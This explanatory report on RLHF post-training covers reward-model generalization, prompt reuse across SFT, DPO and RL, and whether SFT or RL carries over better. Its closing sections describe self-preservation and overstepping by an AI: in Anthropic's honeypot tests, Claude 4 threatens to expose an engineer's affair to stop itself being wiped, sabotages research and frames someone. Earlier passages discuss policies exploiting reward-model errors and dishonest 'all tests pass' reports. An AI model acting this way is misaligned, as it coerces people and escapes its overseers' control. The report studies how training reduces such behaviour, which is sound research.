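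The gap also affected later training. The researchers continued DPO on new prompts, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to label fresh responses. After two rounds, the model trained with explicit rewards won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The model trained with implicit rewards won 11.1%, only a percentage point more than before the extra rounds.

A popular explanation was that an implicit reward model is harder to train because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this on the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once, which is hard to solve but has solutions that are easy to check. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, but could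 not produce a single correct route. So recognising good answers doesn't depend on being able to write them.

Their own explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. Let $h(x,y)$ be the network's internal representation of a prompt and response. If training updates only the reward head, one step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ changes the explicit reward of some other response $\bar y$, to a new prompt $\bar x$, in proportion to

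$$\big\langle h(\bar x, \bar y),\; h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-) \big\rangle.$$

The new response's reward increases if its representation is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected response's. Its wording affects the reward only through the representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

The implicit reward depends on how much training changes the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers others. Suppose a one-word answer is "yes" with probability 40%, "no" with 30%, "sure" with 20% and "nope" with 10%, and the training data rank "yes" above "no". A few updates might move "yes" to 81%, "no" to 4%, "sure" to 10% and "nope" to 5%. The probabilities of "sure" and "nope" have both halved, so the two words have the same implicit reward, and the model has learned nothing about which is better. Razin and colleagues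 prove that for one-token responses, when the representations stay fixed, the implicit reward's accuracy on words absent from the training data stays at exactly 50%.

The failure can be worse with longer responses. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four hand-written replies of each sort. Both kinds ranked these replies perfectly when the statements were new. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models fell to about 2% accuracy because they had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards. The researchers didn't freeze the representations in this experiment, so the effect also occurs outside the simplified setting that the theory assumes.

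On ordinary preference data the pattern is less extreme and less tidy. The table gives average accuracy over six language models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
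| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row goes against the general finding. Razin and colleagues don't explain it, and it may not replicate. Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit versions of a Gemma reward model on the same chat dataset and tested them on a benchmark's reasoning section. The explicit version scored 83% and the implicit one 72%. The implicit scores from the two experiments agree, but the explicit scores are 21 points apart. The test sets and language models differ somewhat, but a gap that large suggests that training details strongly affect how an explicit reward model handles a new subject.

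In the last row, neither kind of reward model did noticeably better than guessing on chat and code after training on mathematics, whereas in GENIES, LLaMA-30B generalized from Python to history with apparent ease. The bad answers in GENIES fail to follow the instruction, while two chat responses often differ only in how good they are. How well a reward model seems to generalize therefore depends partly on how much worse the bad answers are than the good ones.

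### Looking for disagreements

Developers can also tune their models to fixed test sets. Malik and colleagues reduced this risk in RewardBench 2 by taking about 70% of its prompts from unpublished human queries. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, went further by choosing test cases on which the reward models disagreed.

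They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, in versions that a language model had rewritten to be new and harder, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored everything, and the team rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models $A$ and $B$, they then picked the ten response pairs with the largest value of

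$$\big|\,[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)]\,\big|,$$

which are the pairs on which the two differ most about how much better one response is. Claude Sonnet 4 decided who was right. On a sample of 200 pairs it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. The whole competition needed 450 judgements, and its rankings hardly changed over five runs with different prompts.

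The best model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its disputed pairs. The worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed on 24.9%, although it does far better on RewardBench 2. The DeBERTa model that LeVine and colleagues tested came eighth, with 36.7%.

These percentages depend on which models are compared. When two models pick different responses, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the average has to be close to 50% however good the models are (it is 49.9%). A score of 24.9% means that the model was wrong in three quarters of its disagreements with these other models, but it may be right on most ordinary pairs. The rescaling could also distort the ranking. If a model's scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt, rescaling shrinks the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt. Its disagreements will then be mostly the cases in which the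 other model's scores were furthest apart.

One failure that Luo and colleagues describe is "context insensitivity", or applying the same standard to every task, whether it calls for analysis, creative writing or technical detail. In the terms used above, $b$ outweighs $m$. Not all of their examples are convincing. In one, a user asks what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, and both responses correctly explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth. The judge preferred the longer response and a Skywork model preferred the shorter one, but this difference is as much a matter of taste as an error.

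Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 of the disputed pairs raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8% to 59.9%, with the largest gains on mathematics and on questions with several equally good answers. Its safety score fell from 78.0% to 76.4%.

*reWordBench* (2025) rewords reward models' inputs in various ways without changing which response should rank higher. It reports that the models become more robust when they are also trained to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. This training helped even with transformations that have little to do with paraphrasing, so a narrow kind of training carried over to other kinds of change.

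### Keeping the language model inside the reward model

If an explicit reward model generalizes through its internal representations, damage to those representations should hurt it most on unfamiliar input. Standard training risks such damage. The developer replaces the part of the language model that predicts tokens with a reward head that has random weights, then trains the whole network. Early in training, the random head sends essentially arbitrary corrections back into the network, which can distort features the model learned from trillions of tokens.

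Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed keeping the token-predicting part, called the language-model head, next to the new reward head. Both read the same internal representations, and training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{text}}.$$

The first is the usual pairwise loss. The second measures how well the network can still generate text, so an update that improves the ranking of responses at the cost of the network's grasp of language is no longer free. The simplest version of the text loss uses only the preferred response $y_w$ from each pair:

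$$L_{\mathrm{text}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big)\big].$$

For a response of realistic length, $\pi(y_w\mid x)$ is tiny, so the gradient of this loss is almost the same as $\beta$ times the gradient of ordinary SFT. In effect, the network learns to imitate good responses while it learns to score them. The method needs no extra data and no second reward model.

The researchers derived the text loss by looking for a reward model that holds up against the policy most likely to exploit it. Expressing this as an optimisation problem produces two extra terms, a DPO loss and an SFT loss. The derivation treats the policy as a fixed function of the reward, but the practical method gives the two heads separate weights, so the theory motivates the method without proving that it works. Liu and colleagues, whose coverage guarantee appeared earlier, derived their imitation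 term for DPO from a similar adversarial problem.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained reward models from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using either 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons. They tested the reward models on held-out pairs and on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and human judgements of MT-Bench answers.

| Comparisons | Method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
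|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Three standard models combined | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Three standard models combined | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With the larger training set, the text loss added 1.1 points on familiar data, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. With a tenth of the data, it added more on all three. On both unfamiliar datasets, the model trained with the text loss on the smaller set also beat the standard model trained on the larger one. Freezing the language model and training only a new head gave the worst results at 400,000 comparisons (63.8%, 66.4% and 69.5%), so the pretrained features need some adjustment, which the text loss limits.

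Yang and colleagues also used the reward models for PPO, with a larger reward model in place of human judgement. When they used standard reward models, the policy's score from the reward model it was trained on kept rising while its score from the larger model soon began to fall, which is the usual sign that a policy is exploiting errors. With the text loss, both scores rose together. The larger model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on the full version of the same dataset, so it may share some of the errors it was meant to detect. The same model appears to have later placed third in the discrepancy competition, where it lost about a third of its disputes.

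The researchers tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters. Both unfamiliar datasets change the prompts and responses together, so the gains can't be attributed to either change alone. Keeping more of the base model presumably also keeps more of its biases, including the kind that led one family of reward models to favour "love" and another "freedom".

### How much is due to prompts and how much to responses

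Few experiments change one and hold the other fixed. Lin and colleagues tried, by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, but a summary of a news article is also a new kind of response. The cleanest comparisons are these, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Experiment | Only the prompts are new | Only the responses are new |
|---|---|---|
| LeVine and colleagues, translation | 2.0 | 6.6 |
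| Razin and colleagues, agreement task, explicit reward | 0 | 0 |
| Razin and colleagues, agreement task, implicit reward | 0 | about 98 |
| Razin and colleagues, reworded or translated chat, explicit reward | not tested | 8.7 |

When the task stays the same, responses cause most of the reward model's errors. In the translation experiment, they account for roughly three quarters of the loss. It is therefore more urgent for developers to collect new comparisons as RL changes the policy's style than to collect more prompts of the same kind.

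Prompts still affect how accurately reward models judge. In all of these tests, the better response stays better after the change, so a reward model could do well while making little use of the prompt. The GENIES probes remove that shortcut, and accuracy fell to about the level of guessing even though the responses looked ordinary. Those failures come from the relation between prompt and response, and a translation test can't detect them. No one seems to have repeated the probes as broadly on current reward models, so it is unknown how much of the problem remains in 2026.

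Honesty about code depends on this relation. "All tests pass" and "two tests fail" are both fluent, relevant and familiar, and the test log in the prompt determines which is honest. A developer could check whether a reward model uses the log by scoring the same two reports under two logs, one with failures and one without. The correct report changes with the log, so a bias toward either sentence helps under one log and hurts under the other. A reward model whose scores did not depend on the log would get exactly 50% on a set of such pairs, however well it did on the benchmarks.

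## Whether later stages should use the same prompts as the demonstrations

Even a reward model that reads the test log correctly can train the policy only on the prompts the developer provides. Suppose the medical developer has already written demonstrations for 20,000 questions. Reusing those questions in the next stage takes no extra work, while new ones take effort to collect but train the model on more situations.

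"The same prompts" can mean identical prompts or different prompts from the same sources. Experiments on the step from SFT to preference training mostly vary how many prompts the two stages share and keep the sources fixed. The main experiment on the step from reward model to RL varies the sources.

### From demonstrations to preference data

Lambert and colleagues ran the best-known test while building Tülu 3. They compared DPO on 100,000 prompts the model had already seen in SFT with DPO on prompts from the same public datasets that they had left out of SFT. The unused prompts gave a slightly higher average score, but the best mixtures contained both kinds. In the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter model, about 134,000 of the 271,000 comparisons used prompts from SFT.

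Another of their comparisons points the opposite way. It used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A preference mixture whose WildChat prompts had all appeared in SFT averaged 62.27, and adding unused WildChat prompts lowered the average to 61.55. Because this test added prompts instead of swapping them, it also changed how much of the mixture came from WildChat. The final mixture for the 70-billion-parameter model still included the unused prompts.

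These differences are hard to distinguish from random variation. When the team repeated SFT with different random seeds, the average ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for the smaller model and from 70.0 to 72.6 for the larger one. They report no such repeats for the DPO comparisons. Reusing prompts seems to have done little harm.

Having few distinct prompts seems to matter more. The team started with a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses. Four responses can form six pairs, so they expanded the dataset to 383,000 comparisons without adding prompts. The larger version did about as well as the original, and slightly worse on three benchmarks, but adding comparisons with new prompts improved several scores. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, also found that repeating prompts with varied responses did not necessarily improve DPO, and recommends diverse, unique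 prompts.

A theoretical result gives one reason to expect this. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error in estimating a policy's average reward from $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each. The bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}.$$

More responses per prompt shrink only the second term of the bound. Going from one response per prompt to six cuts the total by about 30%, while using six times as many prompts cuts it by 59%. The bound applies to measuring a fixed policy, not to DPO, but in both cases extra responses give no information about how the model behaves on missing prompts.

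### Attempts to repeat the result

The closest repetition of the Tülu comparison is a very small study. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets and scored them with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with a reference. DPO on the sonnets already used in SFT raised the score by 0.19 points, and DPO on unseen sonnets raised it by 0.28. Making 325 comparisons from only 65 prompts brought no gain.

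However, the researchers had to hold back half of their sonnets from SFT to have unseen prompts for DPO, so the model trained on the other half started DPO about 0.29 points lower than the one that reused its prompts, and finished 0.20 points lower. A developer with few prompts may therefore do better to use all of them in both stages, though these differences are too small to be strong evidence.

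Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, offer indirect evidence on a larger scale. They applied the Tülu preference data to two models trained with SFT on Tülu's demonstrations and to six trained on other SFT data. The first two gained 3.9 and 3.0 points in average score across 14 benchmarks, while the other six gained between 1.3 and 4.3, averaging 3.0. If reused prompts were nearly useless, the first two should have gained much less than the other six. The comparison is loose, since the models differ in many ways. Two of the six are also OLMo models from the Allen Institute, which made Tülu, so their SFT data may share prompts with Tülu.

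Choosing comparisons carefully made a clearer difference. Djuhera and colleagues filtered five public datasets by prompt quality, difficulty, task type and whether an independent reward model agreed with the preference label. In four of the five datasets, the reward model disagreed with the label on 20% to 30% of pairs. The filtered set was 30% smaller than the Tülu set and beat it by 2.1 and 2.5 points on the two Tülu-trained models. Developers with limited time to work on preference data should probably check the labels before worrying about reusing prompts.

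These results are only weak evidence about values. The Tülu average covers twelve scores, only one of which is for safety, so a ten-point fall in safety would lower it by less than a point. The two can also move in opposite directions. When Lambert and colleagues removed WildChat from the SFT data, the average fell from 60.1 to 58.9 while the safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2. Removing the safety data instead cut the safety score to 74.7 and left most other skills about the same. A mixture chosen for its average could therefore be a poor choice for honesty, and nobody could tell from the average.

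### A much larger effect in RL

Reusing prompts did far more damage in an experiment that applied RL after SFT. Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, trained Qwen3-8B to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language that a computer can check. The model had to state each theorem correctly but not prove it.

SFT used 20,000 statements with their translations. RL then used about 16,000 statements, of which 0%, 30% or 100% had appeared in SFT. A translation received no reward if Lean rejected it. Otherwise, another language model scored how faithful the translation was to the original. The table shows how often a single attempt was both valid and faithful on two sets of competition and exam problems.

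| Training | Gaokao (Chinese entrance exam) | Putnam (university competition) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.0% | 14.3% |
| SFT, then RL with no reused prompts | 51.4% | 23.6% |
| SFT, then RL with 30% reused | 48.6% | 22.9% |
| SFT, then RL with 100% reused | 40.6% | 14.7% |

With full reuse, the RL stage wasted computing power. The run with 30% reuse suggests that reused prompts are useless rather than harmful. If they added nothing and every fresh prompt helped equally, 70% fresh prompts should give 70% of the gain from using only fresh prompts, or 7.3 points on the Gaokao problems and 6.5 on the Putnam problems. The actual gains were 7.6 and 8.6.

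Su and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to translate the reused statements, so RL had nothing left to teach. Their algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), makes this plausible. It samples eight responses to a prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)},$$

so the policy learns only from differences within the group. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model that passes 60% of the time gets eight identical results on about 2% of prompts. A model that passes 99% of the time gets them on 92% of prompts.

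This could also explain why reusing prompts mattered so little for Tülu. DPO gets a training signal from any two responses that differ in quality, even on a familiar prompt. A reward model that scores honesty on a continuous scale would rarely give eight responses the same score, so reuse might hurt RL for values less than RL for Lean, though nobody appears to have tested this.

The experiment also has a confound that matters for the developer's choice. The run with no reuse used about 36,000 distinct prompts over both stages, and the run with full reuse used 20,000. Fresh prompts may have helped because they were new to the model at that point, or because they increased the total number of distinct prompts. The team expected the three RL sets to be about equally difficult but did not check.

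### When the reward model and the policy use different prompts

Malik and colleagues studied the other step, from reward model to RL. They ran PPO on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, using prompts from the Tülu preference data, and changed only the reward model. Of the 17 reward models, some were trained on Tülu's preference data, some on a dataset from the company Skywork, and some on both. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

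| Reward model's starting point | Its preference data | Number | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Tülu 8B model | Tülu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 57.0 and 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The remaining three were poor reward models that the team included for contrast, and one of them lowered the policy's score to 38.0. On average, PPO gained 6.0 points with the well-matched reward models, 3.7 with the Skywork-only ones and 1.5 with those built on Llama Instruct.

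The gap for the Skywork-only reward models shrinks when the comparison is limited to models with the same training settings. One Skywork-only model had the same learning rate and number of training passes as three of the matched models. It led to a score of 58.5, one to two points below the matched models' 59.5, 60.3 and 60.4. Two of those three matched models, trained on the same data with the same settings, led to scores 0.8 points apart. The other Skywork-only model did worse, but it trained for two passes and no matched model had the same settings.

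Even one or two points may not be the fault of the prompts, because the preference sets differ in almost everything else:

- Tülu's has about 270,000 comparisons and Skywork's about 80,000. On RewardBench 2, using only part of either set made reward models worse.
- GPT-4o labelled the Tülu comparisons. Skywork's come from existing datasets with their own labels.
- Tülu's set includes responses written by the Tülu SFT model, which is the very policy that PPO then trained. A reward model that learned from it had already seen answers in that policy's style.

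The two datasets also produce reward models with different strengths. Among reward models built on Tülu SFT, the best one trained on Tülu's data scored 74.3 on factual accuracy and 81.1 on safety, while the best one trained on Skywork's scored 62.9 and 88.0. The benchmarks for the final policy mostly measure knowledge and skill, which favours Tülu's data because of its advantage in factual accuracy. A safety test might have favoured Skywork's.

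Adding Skywork's data to Tülu's did no visible harm. The reward model seems to need enough data that resembles the RL prompts, but its training set can include other data too. The coverage view predicts this result, but we would also expect it if the Tülu data were simply better for these benchmarks.

### Separating prompts from responses

Tang and colleagues provide a way to think about the two kinds of mismatch separately. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on data like its own training data. They show that its average error on the policy's responses during RL is at most

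$$C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}} \times \varepsilon.$$

The first factor compares how common each prompt is in RL, $d_{\mathrm{RL}}(x)$, with how common it was in the preference data, $d_{\text{label}}(x)$:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_{\text{label}}}\left[\left(\frac{d_{\mathrm{RL}}(x)}{d_{\text{label}}(x)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

The second factor, $C_{\text{policy}}$, does the same for responses, on whichever prompt has the worst mismatch. With the shares from the earlier tool-use example (0.1% of the preference data and 20% of the RL prompts), $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is about 6.4. If RL also leads the policy to write only responses that the models that generated the preference data would have written one time in 10,000, $C_{\text{policy}}$ is 100. Both factors describe the worst case, but they multiply, and the response factor can easily be larger. It also grows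 during training, while the prompt factor stays fixed once the developer has chosen the prompts.

Replacing Tülu's preference data with Skywork's changes both factors at once, so the experiment by Malik and colleagues can't show which one caused the loss. Their largest drop, where the policy scored only 56.4, is harder to explain. The reward model in that run was built on Llama Instruct and used exactly the Tülu preference data, so both factors were the same as for the matched models when PPO began.

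The three reward models built on Llama Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2 than any of the matched ones. They were also the best of all 17 at picking the best of 16 responses that the Tülu SFT model had already written. They trained the policy poorly even though they could score its early responses well. One possible explanation comes from *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which argues that a reward model fitted to the policy's early responses becomes unreliable as RL changes those responses, even with unlimited training data. It remains unclear why this should be worse for a reward model that started from Llama Instruct.

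Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share the same base model and differ only in their later training, so the problem came from a mismatch in that later training rather than from pretraining. This result therefore doesn't support the view that the pretrained model determines what is learned.

### Whether RL carries over better than SFT

The choice of prompts matters less for a stage whose training carries over better to new prompts. For several years, the usual view was that RL carries over better than SFT. Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RL from a reward model on summarising and following instructions. RL did better on new inputs, especially those least like the training data, but its responses were less varied. Chu and colleagues (2025) summed up the view as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" after tests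 on puzzles with altered rules. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still warns that SFT may generalize less well.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the gap in the puzzle results to the prompts. They used Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and an arithmetic card game. In the Sokoban demonstrations, the prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the researchers renamed the moves, for instance to the digits 1 to 4, and explained the new names in the prompt, the SFT model's success rate fell from 98% to zero.

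To find out why, the researchers built a version in which the prompt asked for digits but the game accepted only the old words. The same model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions. They had never changed in its training data, so it had not needed to use them. When the researchers gave every demonstration its own random names for the moves, the problem mostly disappeared.

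| Training of the Qwen model | Original names | Three sets of new names | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, names varied | 91% | 84% to 92% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning and moves, names varied | 100% | 97% to 100% | 40% |
| RL after a short round of SFT | 90% | 55% to 76% | 10% |

Varying the names did not help with harder puzzles, for which the model also needed demonstrations with written reasoning. So varying one feature of the training data helped only with changes in that feature, as in Herd's example of forks with an unfamiliar number of tines. The comparison with RL is a little unfair because the RL runs appear to have used only the standard names.

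Variety in the responses can matter too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on twelve other reasoning tasks, including science and planning. RL raised their main model's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but scored lower than RL on the other tasks.

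RL, however, had learned from eight attempts at each problem, so the researchers gave SFT more solutions to the same problems. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. With about 138,000 solutions, including wrong ones, it matched RL, and with the right mix of sources it did better. The larger sets contained more of the rare solution methods, and the models used them more often on the new tasks.

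This seems to conflict with the finding that repeated prompts don't help DPO, but the enlarged Tülu dataset only paired the same four responses in new ways, while Hou and colleagues added solutions the model had never seen. Repeating a prompt may be worthwhile if each repetition shows a different good way to respond. The Ling models are some evidence against this, since repeating prompts with varied responses in their training brought no clear benefit.

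Much of the best SFT data in both papers came from models that had already gone through RL. This qualifies the claim that SFT can match RL, because SFT was partly copying what RL had found. The exception is the plain Sokoban demonstrations, which came from a search algorithm. SFT on these demonstrations, with varied move names, beat RL on renamed moves.

### Reasoning is not honesty

In these experiments, a program could check every answer. No program can check honesty on most prompts, so RL has to rely on a reward model, and what it teaches from that model's errors can generalize to new prompts as readily as good behavior would. Demonstrations avoid the reward model's errors, but the model being trained can still learn the wrong lesson from them.

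Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring values because they tested which responses a judge preferred, but a preferred summary isn't necessarily honest. In the dispatcher experiments by Baines and colleagues, the charter documents had less effect when followed by RL than when followed by SFT, but that doesn't directly compare how well SFT and RL themselves carry over to new prompts.

The Sokoban result suggests varying the instructions, the format and the assistant's stated job across demonstrations, which is easy to try. If every medical demonstration begins with the same instructions to a medical assistant, the model may learn to be honest regardless of those instructions, or only when it sees them. The developer can't tell which from the training data. Varying these features would at least keep the model's honesty from depending on one version of them. It wouldn't give the model practice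 in situations that the demonstrations leave out, such as finding a failed test after forty steps of work.

### An experiment on overlap alone

No experiment so far has changed prompt overlap and nothing else. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. If $S$ is the set of SFT prompts and $P$ the set used in the next stage, then

$$|S \cup P| = |S| + |P| - |S \cap P|.$$

With both stages fixed in size, more overlap always means fewer distinct prompts in total. Two runs can't separate these effects, but three can. The developer could split 20,000 medical questions at random into halves $A$ and $B$:

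| Run | SFT | Next stage | Distinct prompts | Next-stage prompts seen in SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | $A$, two passes | $A$ | 10,000 | 100% |
| Fresh | $A$, two passes | $B$ | 20,000 | 0% |
| Broad | $A$ and $B$, one pass | $B$ | 20,000 | 100% |

If the fresh and broad runs beat the reuse run by the same amount, the gain comes from the total number of prompts, and the developer can reuse prompts as long as there are enough of them. If only the fresh run beats the reuse run, the model benefits from new prompts at the later stage. Swapping $A$ and $B$ and repeating every run with several random seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

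Everything else has to stay the same, including the base model, the number of updates, the number of comparisons and the judge that labels them. Each run's own SFT model should write the responses for the next stage by the same procedure, so that no run trains on another model's style. The halves should also match in difficulty, since *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) found that hard prompts contribute little to DPO. It also found that the average reward of about ten sampled responses is a stable measure of a prompt's difficulty.

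The step from reward model to RL needs a separate experiment. The developer would train one reward model on $A$ and another on $B$, from the same starting model, then use each to train a copy of the same policy on $B$. To test whether the kind of prompt matters, rather than whether the prompts are identical, $A$ could consist of legal questions, with responses from the same models and labels from the same judge. This would change $C_{\text{prompt}}$ while keeping $C_{\text{policy}}$ as equal as possible at the start. Measuring each reward model's accuracy on $B$ before RL would show whether a worse policy came from worse judgements.

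The developer should test each model after its last training stage, because earlier scores could be misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that scores after SFT explain only 43% of the variation in scores after RL, and that the best model after SFT is usually not the best one at the end. The developer should score skill and honesty separately. The honesty test should use code reports, which none of the runs trained on, and include cases where the user plainly hopes to hear that every test passed.

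## Whether alignment taught in conversation holds when the model acts with tools

When the medical model starts work in a code repository, the format of its prompts changes along with the topic. They now include a software company's system prompt, definitions of tools for reading files and running tests, and long outputs from those tools. Much of what the model writes is now tool calls, which are short structured commands for the surrounding software to execute, rather than text for a person. The model may take dozens of steps before anyone reads a report from it.

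Anthropic made this move from conversation to tool use with Claude 4. Its account of what went wrong makes this the best-documented case of a model failing on prompts that had almost nothing in common with its safety training.

### Why Claude 4 turned to blackmail

In the blackmail scenario, the model acts as a company's email agent with a goal such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that a colleague named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. This is a honeypot evaluation, a test that gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

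Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Some other part of training, such as the part meant to improve capabilities, had generalized badly.
- The safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on its pretraining.

They concluded that the misbehaviour came from a gap in the training, which was almost entirely on chat. That had been enough only while people mostly used the models for chat. Their evidence is that better safety demonstrations reduced the misbehaviour, that documents about well-behaved AIs also reduced it without any change to the later training, and that RL on harmlessness reduced it further.

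The RL result counts against the idea that harmlessness training had encouraged blackmail. The other two results are weaker evidence, because good data could counteract a bad habit wherever the habit came from. Capabilities training could still have contributed, since the RL runs used only prompts about harmlessness. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning aligned models on agentic tasks made them more willing to carry out harmful ones. Anthropic could check whether capabilities training has this effect by running the honeypot tests at intervals during RL on coding tasks alone.

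Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under names other than Claude, which is more specific evidence for the gap. Kutasov and colleagues picked the other names at random and changed nothing else in the scenario, which concerned sabotaging cancer research, so the name must have caused the difference. They infer that a different name detaches the model from the character that safety training had shaped. A simpler explanation, based on the coverage view, is that the name is one of the few features the scenario shares with the training prompts. Either way, using the name Claude only reduced the bad behaviour, and the rate was still high. The result also matters in practice because companies often rename the assistant.

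### Near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like the ones in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use the unethical option, and trained the model to imitate them. Across three honeypot tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

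Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's own reward model worked even worse. The researchers think the reward model, like Claude, had a poor grasp of how to behave in such settings. If so, the gap in coverage affected the reward model as well as Claude.

Changing the responses helped far more. The team generated transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, then deleted those instructions before training. The AI in the transcripts still refused to misbehave, but now it tended to explain why. In a transcript generated without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses ship repairs considers sabotaging a rival system and dismisses the idea in two sentences. In one generated with them, an AI recognises that changing performance data would be falsification, agrees that the performance measure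 is unfair, and decides to object through proper channels. Training on transcripts with such reasons cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on a larger set of them cut it to about 1%.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

The team then tried prompts much less like the tests. In these, a user describes a difficult situation in which breaking a norm or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and Claude gives advice. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid. Attackers are exploiting the rule that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network, and the user asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

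Three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | none | 22% |
| Near-copies, AI declines the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, AI also gives ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, AI also gives ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
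| Advice, full procedure | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | not stated | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | not stated | 19% |

The advice model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader audit in which another model looks for many kinds of bad conduct. Training on near-copies of the honeypots had not reduced misalignment on such audits. Among production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence.

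### Whether more overlap is better

At first sight, these results refute the claim that training data works better the more it resembles the test. In the advice prompts, the user faced the dilemma and the model took no action. The near-copies resembled the test in almost every respect, but training on them took 28 times as many tokens to do as well as the advice prompts.

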